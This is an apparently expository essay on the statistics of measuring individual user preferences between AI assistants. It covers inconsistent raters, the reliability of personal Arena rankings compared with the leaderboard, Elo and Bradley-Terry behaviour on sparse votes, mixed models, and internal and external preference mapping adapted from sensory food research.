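Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people in many countries talked to AI models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. In the most striking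 case, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same offer of help in reply to "Hello".

They sorted the 44 cases into four types:

- **Non-attitudes** (25 cases) are ratings from people who have no real opinion but answer because the task requires it. The "Hello" ratings are an example.
- **Constructed preferences** (14 cases) are opinions that people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
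- **Measurement artifacts** (4 cases) come from carelessness or confusion about the task. One person gave 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- **Genuine preferences** (1 case) are real views, which may not yet be settled. One person gave 63 and 85 to a response that agreed with a political statement.

These counts include only cases where the scores disagreed, so they leave out the people, possibly many, who rated the same response alike. The 57 percent is therefore not the share of all ratings, or of raters, that lack a real opinion. Estimates of inconsistency in PRISM also vary, from 20 percent of 683 pairs of very similar items in the main analysis to 55 percent of nearly 44,000 pairs in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold.

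The sorting also relied on judgment. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference that would explain it, and they put all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic exchanges in this category. But a user might well have a view on a cheerful greeting, or like it at the start of a conversation and find it irritating later. PRISM was also not designed as a retest. After the opening turn, people rated two responses from the same model at once, and a short prompt can easily produce the same reply twice. Some of the 44 cases may therefore be the same reply shown twice on one screen, which would make them closer to identical pairs than to repeats.

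People's answers depend on how the question is asked, even with no delay between answers. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 returning PRISM participants talked to four models side by side, then both ranked and rated them at the end of each trial. Ranking and rating produced the same favourite in 68.8 percent of trials, compared with about 25 percent expected by chance. A tester should therefore ask exactly the same question on a repeat, because the effect of a different method could be mistaken for a change in preference.

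The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs that they considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The wording may explain some of that difference, however, because the whole group rated one version about 15 points more harmful than the other on average.

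Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11 percent), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 (7 percent). The published figure probably adds the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, on which a change of raters can easily tip the majority.

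Inconsistency had a different meaning in this analysis, too. It did not count failed repeats. For each theme, such as privacy, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that person's scores picked at random

A low value means that someone gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. But Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that inconsistent raters are too lenient. Another possibility is that people who consider nearly everything on a sensitive theme harmful look more consistent than people who distinguish between prompts.

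### Objections to the reanalysis

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, including that statistical models can already account for the noise, for instance by giving each rater a separate level of consistency in a Bradley-Terry model. They reply that someone with no opinion needs different treatment from someone whose opinion depends on context, and that the errors don't cancel out because inconsistent raters tend to be lenient. The first reply is convincing, but the second depends on the doubtful measure of inconsistency.

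Another objection is that raters were not paying attention. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and type of content. They say even a few repeats would help, and estimate that these would add $250 to a $5,000 rating project. They also respond to the suggestion that human ratings will matter less as developers find other ways to train models, arguing that people still decide what counts as helpful or safe. That objection has little force against a test of fit, which measures the user's own liking.

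They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering ratings improves the models trained on them. They also accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference worth recording. In a test of fit, a user who favours P three times out of four would contradict themselves on many repeated comparisons, but P would still suit them better.

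### What to do with inconsistent users

Some food researchers remove people who report a preference between identical samples. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, found that this leaves far fewer participants, though it removes fewer people when the answers refer to buying instead of liking. The rule would remove most participants if 70 percent reported a false preference, as in the chip experiments. It would also remove people who choose consistently between different products and report a false preference only because they dislike saying "no preference".

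Sipos, Ágoston and colleagues (2023), in *How to measure consumer's inconsistency in sensory testing?*, checked instead whether a person's different ratings of the same biscuit fit together. They had 100 people rate ten kinds of biscuit, nine of them with added bee pollen, both for liking and on a "just about right" scale. They expected people to like an attribute less the further it was from "just about right". A statistical test confirmed this pattern for 88 people, and they labelled the other 12 inconsistent. The check involved no repeats, so it can't show whether a person would give the same ratings again.

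The 12 gave much the same average scores as everyone else but used a narrower range of the scales. Sipos and colleagues recommend running the analysis with and without such people, and generally prefer to base conclusions on the consistent ones. But some of the 12 may not have cared much about the biscuits. The person with the worst score chose "neither like nor dislike" together with "just about right" for 29 of 90 judgments. Someone could sensibly answer this way if they found nothing wrong with a biscuit's margarine smell but didn't enjoy it either. The lemonade study also showed that the version people call "just right" isn't always the one they like best.

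A constructed example shows why the choice of filter matters. Three users each judge 20 comparisons of P and Q twice, and most other users prefer P.

| User | Usual favourite | Agrees with the majority | Same choice on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | Yes | 18 of 20 |
| B | Q | No | 18 of 20 |
| C | P | Yes | 10 of 20 |

A filter that removes people who disagree with the majority would discard B, who has an unusual but steady taste, and keep C, who may be guessing. Repeats give the tester reason to doubt C instead of B. They can't detect someone who consistently misreads the question, as can happen when "helpful" has different meanings, so the tester should still ask users to explain some of their choices.

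Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving unreliable raters less weight as an alternative to removing them. This makes sense when a researcher pools many people's ratings, as long as the weights depend on how consistently each person repeats their own ratings and not on agreement with others. Some statistical methods also pull an uncertain person's score towards the group average. For a fit score, pulling towards no preference is safer. Otherwise a user with an uncertain preference for Q would get a score that favours P only because most other people prefer P.

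A study can also discard weak judgments instead of people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this by training and testing its model only on pairs where the participant had called one answer much better. This gives a developer cleaner data, but it would mislead a user choosing an assistant. If P is much better on three tasks and the two assistants are nearly equal on the other 17, a report based only on the three would make the choice seem far more important than it is.

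When a test measures fit for one person, removing that person leaves no one to test. If C's choices don't repeat, the test has found no reliable preference between P and Q, and C can reasonably choose the cheaper or faster one. Before concluding this, the tester can show C the comparisons where the choice changed and ask what was different. A user who picks the short answer on a phone and the long one at a desk has two steady preferences, which the tester can check by repeating the comparisons in each setting.

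## Comparing one person's ranking with the leaderboard

A user who chooses consistently can then check whether their own ranking of assistants differs from the public one. *Personalized Benchmarking*, published in April 2026 by Cristina Gârbacea, Heran Wang and Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined this question for 115 Arena users and concluded that the leaderboard misleads most of them. Much of this finding could come from having too few votes per person.

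### The study of 115 Arena users

The votes come from an early dataset released by LMSYS, the research group that started Arena. It contains 33,000 conversations with 20 models between April and June 2023 (*Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, 2023). Gârbacea and colleagues kept only the 115 of 13,383 users who had voted at least 25 times. These users wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, and the most active wrote 380.

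The researchers ranked the models separately for each user, once with the Bradley-Terry model and once with Elo, the chess rating system. In Elo, every model starts with 1,000 points, and each vote changes a model's points by

change = 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the expected result depends on the current gap in points between the two models. If they have equal points, the winner gains 16 points and the other loses 16.

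The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each user's ranking and the ranking from everyone's votes, leaving out models the user had never tried.

| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the global ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Lowest and highest user | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |
| Users with a statistically reliable correlation | 42.6% | 9.6% |

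Gârbacea and colleagues trust the Bradley-Terry result more. They think it picks up individual preferences that Elo averages away, and they call a single global leaderboard "actively misleading for model selection". The rankings no longer matter because the models in the data, such as the original GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, are long obsolete. The remaining question is whether this method can show that a person's taste differs from the crowd's.

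### Separating taste from noise

A user's ranking can differ from the leaderboard because the user has different tastes or because a few votes give a poor picture of those tastes. To distinguish the two, researchers split each liking score into parts:

score = overall mean + assistant effect + user effect + interaction + error

The mean and the two effects account for the assistant's and the user's average scores. The interaction is how much more or less the user consistently likes that assistant than these averages predict, as in the example of the housing adviser and the tenant. The error is the part of the score that would change if the user judged again.

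The last two parts can't be separated with only one score per user and assistant. In a hypothetical example, the tenant rates Q two points higher than the averages predict, which could be entirely due to taste or entirely due to chance. If the tenant rates Q again a week later with the same result, taste becomes the likelier explanation. Across many users, the covariance between the first and second sets of leftover scores estimates the variance of the interaction, because taste affects both sets while the errors are independent.

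Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, show what this design can reveal. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then rate them all again a week later. These are the results for the half of the group who rated by their own taste:

| Source of variation | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| The picture (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
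| Interaction (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| The rater's general level | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Differences between sessions account for the rest. Without the second session, the researchers could not have separated private taste from error in the painting scores, and would have had only a combined figure of 69.1 percent.

The rater's general level is hard to interpret. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that it may reflect real differences in opinion or just different habits in using the scale. Paired comparisons avoid this problem, because a generous user is equally generous to both answers. But they still mix interaction with error. The error is larger on Arena than in a picture study, because each vote usually concerns a new prompt and a new pair of responses.

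### How noise lowers a correlation

These personal rankings are noisy. If a user casts 59 votes, each comparing two of the 20 models, each model appears in an average of 5.9 comparisons. For a model that would win half its comparisons with this user in the long run, the measured win rate has a standard error of about √(0.25/5.9), or 0.21, so it could easily win two or four of six comparisons.

Reliability is the share of variation that reflects real differences. If a user's true win rates for the 20 models have a standard deviation of 0.10, it is

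reliability = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.19

Unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with anything. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman devised:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

The leaderboard pools thousands of comparisons per model, so its reliability is close to 1. A user whose true preferences correlated at 0.8 with the leaderboard would therefore show a measured correlation of about 0.8 × √0.19, or 0.35. A user who agreed with it perfectly would show about 0.44, almost exactly the average that Gârbacea and colleagues found with Elo.

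The effect also appears in real data. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* took pairs of psychological measures with plenty of data, then recalculated their correlations 1,000 times from smaller samples. As reliability fell, the correlations tended to be too low.

The result depends heavily on the assumed spread of 0.10. The 20 ratings in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) range from 826 to 1,227 and imply a standard deviation of about 0.14 for the average voter's win rates. An individual with strong tastes could have a wider spread, because opposite tastes partly cancel out in the average. The table compares three possibilities.

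| Spread of the user's true win rates | Reliability with 59 votes | Perfect agreement would appear as | True correlation implied by 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The Elo result is therefore compatible with both almost complete agreement and a substantial difference in taste. The figures are approximate because the calculation uses Elo rankings as win rates, ignores ties, and uses 59 as the number of votes, although 59 is the number of different prompts.

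Gârbacea and colleagues could have narrowed the range by measuring how reliable each user's ranking was. Their methods and results include no repeated judgments and no split-half reliability, which compares rankings from two halves of the same user's votes. Their confidence interval for the mean Elo correlation, 0.39 to 0.48, reflects uncertainty about which users were in the sample. Noise lowers the correlation for every user, so resampling the users can't reveal this effect.

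Comparing users who cast many votes with users who cast few is another way to check whether noise explains the disagreement. With a spread of 0.14, a user who agreed perfectly with the leaderboard would show a correlation of about 0.4 after 25 votes and nearly 0.9 after 380. So if noise explains most of the disagreement, the most active users should match the leaderboard much better than the least active. Finding no such difference would strengthen the case for real differences in taste. The data include anonymous user identifiers, so anyone can test this.

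### Why Elo and Bradley-Terry gave different answers

Both methods used the same votes from the same people, so differences in taste can't explain why one gave 0.43 and the other 0.04. With plenty of data, the two methods produce almost the same rankings. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported this for the pooled votes when Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry.

With little data, Elo is cautious. A model needs many wins to move far from 1,000 points, and one that has appeared only once stays near the middle. The Bradley-Terry model, fitted in the usual way, has no such caution. For two assistants compared repeatedly, the estimated difference in strength is

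log(wins / losses)

Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the estimated difference in strength between two assistants is infinite when one wins every comparison. With several assistants, any that wins all its comparisons also gets an infinite estimated strength, and the software stops at some arbitrarily large number.

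In a hypothetical example, model P wins nine of its ten comparisons and model R wins its only one. If all their opponents have 1,000 points, Elo gives P about 1,100 points and R 1,016, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts R first because R has never lost. Unbeaten models are common in personal data. Based on the 2023 ratings, GPT-4 would win about 78 percent of comparisons with the other models, so it would win all six of a typical user's comparisons nearly a quarter of the time.

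Still, good models are more likely to be unbeaten than bad ones, so even a noisy Bradley-Terry ranking should resemble the leaderboard a little. A mean of 0.04 is low enough to raise doubts about the calculation. The researchers used Arena's public code, one version of which is reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024). That version adds up separate tables of wins and ties and skips any pair of models with a missing entry in any of the tables. If a user has recorded any ties, a model counts only if it has won, lost and tied at least once on each side of the screen. Models can easily meet this condition with thousands of votes, but hardly any would with six. Gârbacea and colleagues may well have used another version, since they report a Bradley-Terry result for all 115 users.

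The spread of the Bradley-Terry correlations also looks like noise. Random orderings of 20 models would have an average correlation of zero with the leaderboard and a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. The standard deviation would be larger for users who had tried fewer models, and the study found 0.28. Researchers could test this by simulating 115 users with exactly the leaderboard's preferences, having each vote on the pairs a real user saw, and running the same code. If the simulated users' correlations also averaged about 0.04, the Bradley-Terry result would not be evidence about real users' tastes.

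A personal Elo rating uses only that user's votes and starts every model at the same score, so it pulls the models' scores towards one another. It doesn't pull them towards the leaderboard's order, so it wouldn't exaggerate agreement in the way Gârbacea and colleagues suggest, by smoothing each user's ranking towards the aggregate. One weakness of Elo is that the ratings depend on the order of the votes, so LMSYS averaged them over 1,000 random orders before abandoning the method.

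Sparse data may also inflate differences between groups. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate Bradley-Terry rankings for Arena voters in different languages and found that the spread of ratings was about a hundred times wider than in the global ranking. They take this to mean that people who share a language agree much more closely. However, they included groups with as few as 50 votes to rank 52 models. They also report that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's website in May 2026. A hundred times that gap is 5,000 points, or odds of about three trillion to one in favor of the higher-rated model, which no set of human preferences could support. Random groups of votes gave narrower spreads, so language probably does matter, but we can't tell how much from these ratings.

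There are simple remedies for infinite strengths. Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithm with

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/wins) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/losses)

where a side with no wins or no losses contributes zero. Six wins out of six then give 2.45 instead of infinity. A record of nine wins and one loss gives 1.83, and a single win gives 1, so the better-tested assistant comes out ahead. They designed this for repeated comparisons of the same two models by one user on one task. For a full ranking, the analyst can add a penalty for extreme strengths.

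### Predicting a ranking from topic and style

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. They described each user with ten numbers for topic and 768 for style, such as how formal or blunt the writing was. They trained neural networks on 97 users and tested them on the other 18. Their baseline prediction for every user was the training group's average ratings. Compared with this baseline, the networks reduced the typical error on a standardized scale from 0.688 to 0.450 for Elo and from 0.510 to 0.450 for Bradley-Terry.

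These predictions could be better evidence of real differences than the correlations, because nobody can predict noise from a person's writing. But the researchers chose the networks' design by trying alternatives on the same 18 users, so the reported errors are probably too low. The baseline was also easier to beat than it needed to be, because it always guessed the mean, while the median is the best constant guess when predictions are scored by absolute error, as they were here.

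A fairer test would fix the design in advance and predict the votes of new users. If predictions based on topic and style beat the leaderboard's on those votes, users differ in ways that show in their prompts. Some of the difference may come from their tasks rather than their taste, since a model that writes good code will suit people who ask for code. Differences in tasks still count when measuring fit, because fit concerns a person's own tasks.

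### How many comparisons one person needs

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability rises with more data. Multiplying the number of votes by k changes a reliability of r to

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Raising reliability from 0.2 to 0.8 takes 16 times as many votes (k = 16). A user with 59 votes would need about 940, far more than most people would ever cast.

Testing fewer assistants helps most. For a reliability of 0.8, each assistant needs about 1/σ² comparisons, where σ is the standard deviation of the user's true win rates. Each vote counts towards two assistants, so testing k assistants takes about k/(2σ²) votes in total.

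| Assistants | Votes if σ = 0.10 | Votes if σ = 0.14 | Votes if σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 510 | 250 |
| 6 | 300 | 153 | 75 |
| 3 | 150 | 77 | 38 |

The first figure is 1,000 rather than 940 because the starting reliability was slightly below 0.2. The test becomes practical with three assistants and fairly strong preferences. The user can first rule out most assistants on price, privacy or missing features, and keep ones that behave differently from one another. Separating two nearly identical assistants would take a great many votes, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

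The same arithmetic shows why it is now hard to compare a person's ranking with the whole leaderboard. If 50 models are spread evenly over 50 points, their win rates have a standard deviation of only about 0.02. A user whose preferences were no stronger than that would need around 2,500 comparisons per model. A user with much stronger preferences would need far fewer, but their ranking could hardly match the leaderboard's closely, because the top 50 models have nearly equal scores on it.

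Most of the votes should compare the same few assistants on new tasks, with some exact repeats to check the user's consistency.

### Borrowing information from other users

A mixed model can reduce the number of votes by using other people's choices to fill in what one person's leave uncertain. For choices between two assistants, it adds a personal term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds that user u picks a over b = (s_a − s_b) + (g_ua − g_ub)

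Here s is an assistant's average strength on a logarithmic scale, and g is how much this user's liking for it differs from the average. The model assumes these differences follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, everyone shares the same ranking, so a τ clearly above zero is evidence that users differ.

Food researchers already use such models for individual judges. In *Individual differences in replicated multi-product experiments with Thurstonian mixed models*, Linander, Christensen and colleagues (2019) analyzed repeated paired comparisons of several products in one model, with separate estimates for each judge. Their judges were trying to detect differences between products, but the same structure works for preferences. For AI assistants, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) fitted a related model that also handles ties. This model estimates how preferences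 vary with characteristics such as age, ethnicity and politics, sharing information across demographic groups, but it has no term for the individual user.

In a constructed example, P's true win rate averages 60 percent across users, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. One user has seen P six times and picked it twice, or 33 percent. The standard error is about 20 points, so the user's own result gets a weight of 10²/(10² + 20²), or 0.2. The combined estimate is

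0.2 × 33 + 0.8 × 60 ≈ 55 percent

If the user had picked P in 32 of 96 comparisons, the weight would rise to about 0.8 and the estimate would fall to 39 percent. The starting point could be improved by averaging over a segment, a group of people with similar tastes, instead of over everyone.

The 55 percent estimate is a sensible prediction for someone who has to choose an assistant now, but it isn't evidence that this user agrees with the leaderboard, because it is based mostly on other people's votes. The tester can report it beside the fit score, which should be based on the user's own votes.

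Mixed models also need several votes per user. If each person votes only once, the analyst can't tell whether people hold opposite preferences or everyone is undecided. Aiyer and Shao counted 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in an Arena dataset from January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes usually concerned different models.

Aiyer and Shao build on a 2025 result by Gölz and colleagues, who showed that one vote per person may not be enough to identify the assistant with the highest average utility, however many people take part. In another constructed example, 80 percent of users mildly prefer P and pick it 65 percent of the time, while the other 20 percent strongly prefer Q and pick P only 5 percent of the time. P wins 53 percent of all votes. But if strength of preference is the log odds of a person's choices, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the average favours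 Q slightly, by 0.09. Repeated votes from the same people would reveal the minority's strong preference. This works only if people who care more also choose more consistently, which may not hold for someone who cares a great deal but finds the answers hard to compare.

### What would show a real difference

The clearest sign of personal taste is that people agree with themselves much more than they agree with others. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's first and second ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62, but different people's ratings correlated at only 0.37. For gender, the figures were 0.87 and 0.79, which leaves little room for personal opinion. Personal taste can still play a large part when people's ratings are inconsistent. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, listeners' repeated ratings correlated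 at only 0.49, yet personal taste accounted for 59 to 75 percent of the stable variation, excluding differences in how high each listener's ratings were overall.

Researchers can run a similar check on existing votes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI answers, split its test items in half at random, fitted its preference model to each half and correlated the results. It averaged the correlations over 100 splits and applied a Spearman-Brown correction because each fit used only half the data. The study did this for a whole group, but a tester can split one user's tasks the same way.

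Two hypothetical users, whose rankings both correlate at 0.40 with the leaderboard, show why the check matters. The first user's two half-rankings correlate at 0.67, which the formula converts to a reliability of 0.80 for the full set of votes. Dividing 0.40 by √0.80 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.45, so this user seems to differ from the crowd. The second user's half-rankings correlate at 0.11, which gives a reliability of 0.20 and an estimated true correlation of 0.89, so this user may agree with the leaderboard almost completely.

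The second estimate is very uncertain. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a real correlation can't exceed 1. When reliability is low, the user needs more votes, because a correction can't add the missing information.

Someone testing only two or three assistants can skip correlations, which mean little for so few items, and compare their choices with the leaderboard's prediction. Suppose the leaderboard predicts that P will beat Q 60 percent of the time. A user compares the two assistants on 50 of their own tasks, without knowing which assistant wrote which answer, and picks Q 32 times. If the leaderboard's figure held for this user, Q would win about 20 times, and 32 or more wins would happen less than once in a thousand such tests.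 The user should choose the pair in advance, since anyone who checks dozens of pairs will find a surprising one by luck. If Q wins again on a fresh set of tasks a few weeks later, the user has good reason to choose Q despite the leaderboard.

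## Mapping preferences instead of averaging them

When several users have rated the same assistants, a preference map can show how their tastes relate without averaging them into one ranking. Food researchers draw internal preference maps from the liking ratings alone, and external ones by relating each person's liking to the trained panel's descriptions.

### Internal preference mapping

In this constructed example, six users rate assistants P, Q and R on the nine-point liking scale.

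| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1 to 3 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Users 4 to 6 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Mean | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Q has the highest mean, although it is nobody's favourite. In paired votes, the users split three to three on every pair of assistants, so the Bradley-Terry model gives a three-way tie. Neither summary shows that the users form two groups with opposite tastes.

An internal preference map does reveal them. The analyst draws it in five steps:

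1. Make a table with one row per user and one column per assistant. With real data, each cell would hold the user's average rating over many tasks.
2. Remove both averages. From each rating, subtract the user's mean and the assistant's mean, then add the overall mean. User 1's rating of P becomes 9 − 6.33 − 6 + 6.33 = +3. The first three rows become (+3, 0, −3) and the other three (−3, 0, +3).
3. Find the principal components, which are the directions in which the rows vary most. Here a single direction, (0.71, 0, −0.71), accounts for all the variation.
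4. Draw the assistants as points. The numbers in that direction are their coordinates, so P is at 0.71, Q at 0 and R at −0.71.
5. Draw the users as arrows from the centre. To find where an arrow ends, multiply the user's row by the direction, number by number, and add the results. User 1 gets 3 × 0.71 + 0 × 0 + (−3) × (−0.71), or about 4.2, and user 4 gets about −4.2.

Each user's arrow points towards the assistants that the user likes more than the averages predict. Multiplying user 1's coordinate by P's gives the original +3. Real ratings usually need at least a second component, which turns the line into a flat map.

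An employer who can offer only one assistant should still choose Q. Everyone rates it 7, whereas P or R would leave half the users with an assistant they rate 3. But if users can have different assistants, giving P to the first three and R to the others raises everyone's rating to 9.

With real data, the benefit of matching would look larger than it is. Suppose a user likes three assistants equally, and random error in each rating has a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest of the three ratings will be 0.85 points above the user's true liking. The tester should therefore use ratings from one set of tasks to choose each user's assistant and measure the benefit on another set.

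### Arrow length and the choice of centring

Subtracting averages is called centring, and it changes what the map shows. The usual practice in food research is to subtract only each user's own mean. For the six users above, the options give these results:

| What the analyst subtracts | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The general level of the ratings (87% of variation) | P against R (13%) |
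| Each user's mean | P against R (96%) | Q against the other two (4%) |
| Both means | P against R (100%) | None |

If the analyst subtracts nothing, the largest dimension shows only that all the ratings are above zero. If the analyst subtracts the users' means, the map combines disagreement between the users with their shared tendency to like Q. Gasperi, Rødbotten and Næs (2014), in *Interpretation, validation and segmentation of preference mapping models*, examined how the usual method relates to removing both averages. In tests of apple and raspberry juice, they found that removing both was particularly useful for highlighting differences between consumers.

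The choice also changes what an arrow's length means. When the analyst subtracts only the users' means, a long arrow means that a user's ratings differ a lot between assistants, while a short one means that the user likes them all about equally or has preferences along a dimension the map leaves out. *Understanding Methods for Internal and External Preference Mapping and Clustering* (Yenket, 2011) reviews a study of instant coffee in which 37 percent of consumers gave similar ratings to every sample, so many people may have short arrows.

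When the analyst removes both averages, an arrow's length shows how far the user departs from the average pattern. With the averages in the example, a user who rates the assistants 6, 7 and 6 gets no arrow, despite preferring Q. A user who rates all three 7 has no preference but gets a short arrow pointing away from Q, because the average user likes Q more than the others. This map is therefore good for studying disagreement, but the analyst has to add the averages back before recommending an assistant.

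Some programs also rescale each user's ratings to the same spread. Yenket cites advice against this, because people with almost no preference would then affect the map as much as people with strong ones. A user who rates three assistants 6, 6 and 7 would count as much as one who rates them 1, 1 and 9. But the first user might have a strong preference and avoid the ends of the scale, so repeat ratings are useful here too.

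A map can leave out much of the data. In one apple study from Yenket's review, the map covered 39.5 percent of the variation in liking. With only three assistants, a two-dimensional map always covers 100 percent, because the ratings can vary in only two dimensions once both averages are removed. Even for random ratings, the first dimension would cover at least half. A good fit to three assistants is therefore no evidence that the pattern is real.

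### External preference mapping

The internal map puts P and R at opposite ends but doesn't show what distinguishes them. To find out, the analyst first makes a map of the assistants from the panel's average attribute ratings, usually with principal components again. Assistants with similar descriptions lie close together on it. The analyst then fits a separate equation to each user's liking. The straight-line form is

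liking = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are an assistant's coordinates on the panel's map, b₁ and b₂ measure how much this user's liking rises or falls along each dimension, and a is the user's predicted liking at the centre. This form suits attributes that the user always wants more of or always wants less of.

People often want a moderate amount instead, as with the sugar in lemonade. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950 that each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closer to it. In its simplest form, this gives

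liking = a − c × [(x₁ − i₁)² + (x₂ − i₂)²]

The user's ideal point is (i₁, i₂), a is their liking for an assistant at that point, and c sets how quickly liking falls with distance from it. If the fitted c is negative, (i₁, i₂) is instead the point the user likes least. If the ideal point lies far beyond all the tested assistants, the curve is almost straight over the range they cover, so the simpler form is enough.

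Fitting the wrong form of equation can hide a preference, as a constructed example with one attribute shows. Five assistants have panel scores for detail of 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and a user's liking ratings for them are 4, 7, 8, 7 and 4. The ideal-point equation liking = 8 − (detail − 8)²/9 fits every rating exactly and puts the user's ideal detail score at 8. The best straight line through the same ratings is flat, which wrongly suggests that detail doesn't matter to this user.

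### Why four or five assistants are too few

On a two-dimensional map, the straight-line form has three numbers to estimate for each user: a, b₁ and b₂. The ideal-point form above has four, and is called circular because liking falls equally fast in every direction. An elliptical form, which lets liking fall faster along one dimension than the other, has five, or six if the ellipse can tilt.

An equation with as many adjustable numbers as there are ratings can usually fit those ratings perfectly, whatever they are. With fewer adjustable numbers, it still fits random ratings to some extent. On average, the share of random variation it appears to explain is

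(numbers to estimate − 1) / (assistants − 1)

up to a maximum of 100 percent.

| Form | Numbers to estimate | 4 assistants | 5 assistants | 6 assistants | 12 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 67% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| Circular ideal point | 4 | 100% | 75% | 60% | 27% |
| Elliptical ideal point | 5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 36% |
| Tilted ellipse | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 45% |

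With five assistants, a circular ideal-point model would appear to explain three-quarters of the variation in a person's ratings even if that person answered at random. Food researchers sometimes fit models with almost as little data. One map in Yenket's review shows 115 consumers and six products, and 19 of the consumers have an elliptical model, which requires estimating five numbers from each person's six ratings.

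Varying the system prompt is an easy way to get more assistants to compare. Each pairing of model and prompt counts as a separate assistant, so three models with four prompts each make twelve. The four prompts could ask for short or long answers with few or many qualifications. This helps separate length from hedging, which often go together, since a user who dislikes long, heavily hedged answers may object to only one of the two. The panel should rate all twelve assistants, because an instruction to be brief may also remove caveats.

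Variants of one model share its knowledge and its mistakes, so twelve of them provide less information than twelve unrelated assistants. The analyst can allow for this by giving each model its own average in the equation, which adds two numbers to estimate when there are three models. The user also has more to read and will need several sessions. But the result is easy to use, because reaching the user's ideal point may take only a new system prompt, whereas a food company has to develop a new recipe.

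### What each map explains and misses

| | Internal map | External map |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Users' liking | Users' liking and the panel's descriptions |
| Main result | Which users have similar tastes | Which attributes go with each user's liking |
| A new assistant | Needs users' ratings before it has a place | Gets a predicted liking from the panel's ratings |
| An attribute the panel never rated | Can appear as an unexplained dimension | Is missing |

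Suppose R ends every answer with a question, and the panel has no attribute for this. A user who hates it will have an arrow pointing away from R on the internal map, but the analyst won't know why. The external map may be misleading, because if R's answers are also the warmest, the user will seem to dislike warmth.

The panel's map can leave out even an attribute that the panel has rated. Its main dimensions show where the assistants differ most, which may not be what a user cares about. Yenket notes that some consumers respond to minor attributes that these dimensions leave out. If P, Q and R differ greatly in detail and hedging but only slightly in praise, a two-dimensional map may omit praise. Partial least squares reduces this risk by choosing dimensions that also correlate with liking. In a fragrance study from the same review, the resulting map explained 37 percent of the variation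 in the panel's ratings and 61 percent of the variation in liking. This method can also pick up chance patterns, so its predictions need to be checked against new ratings.

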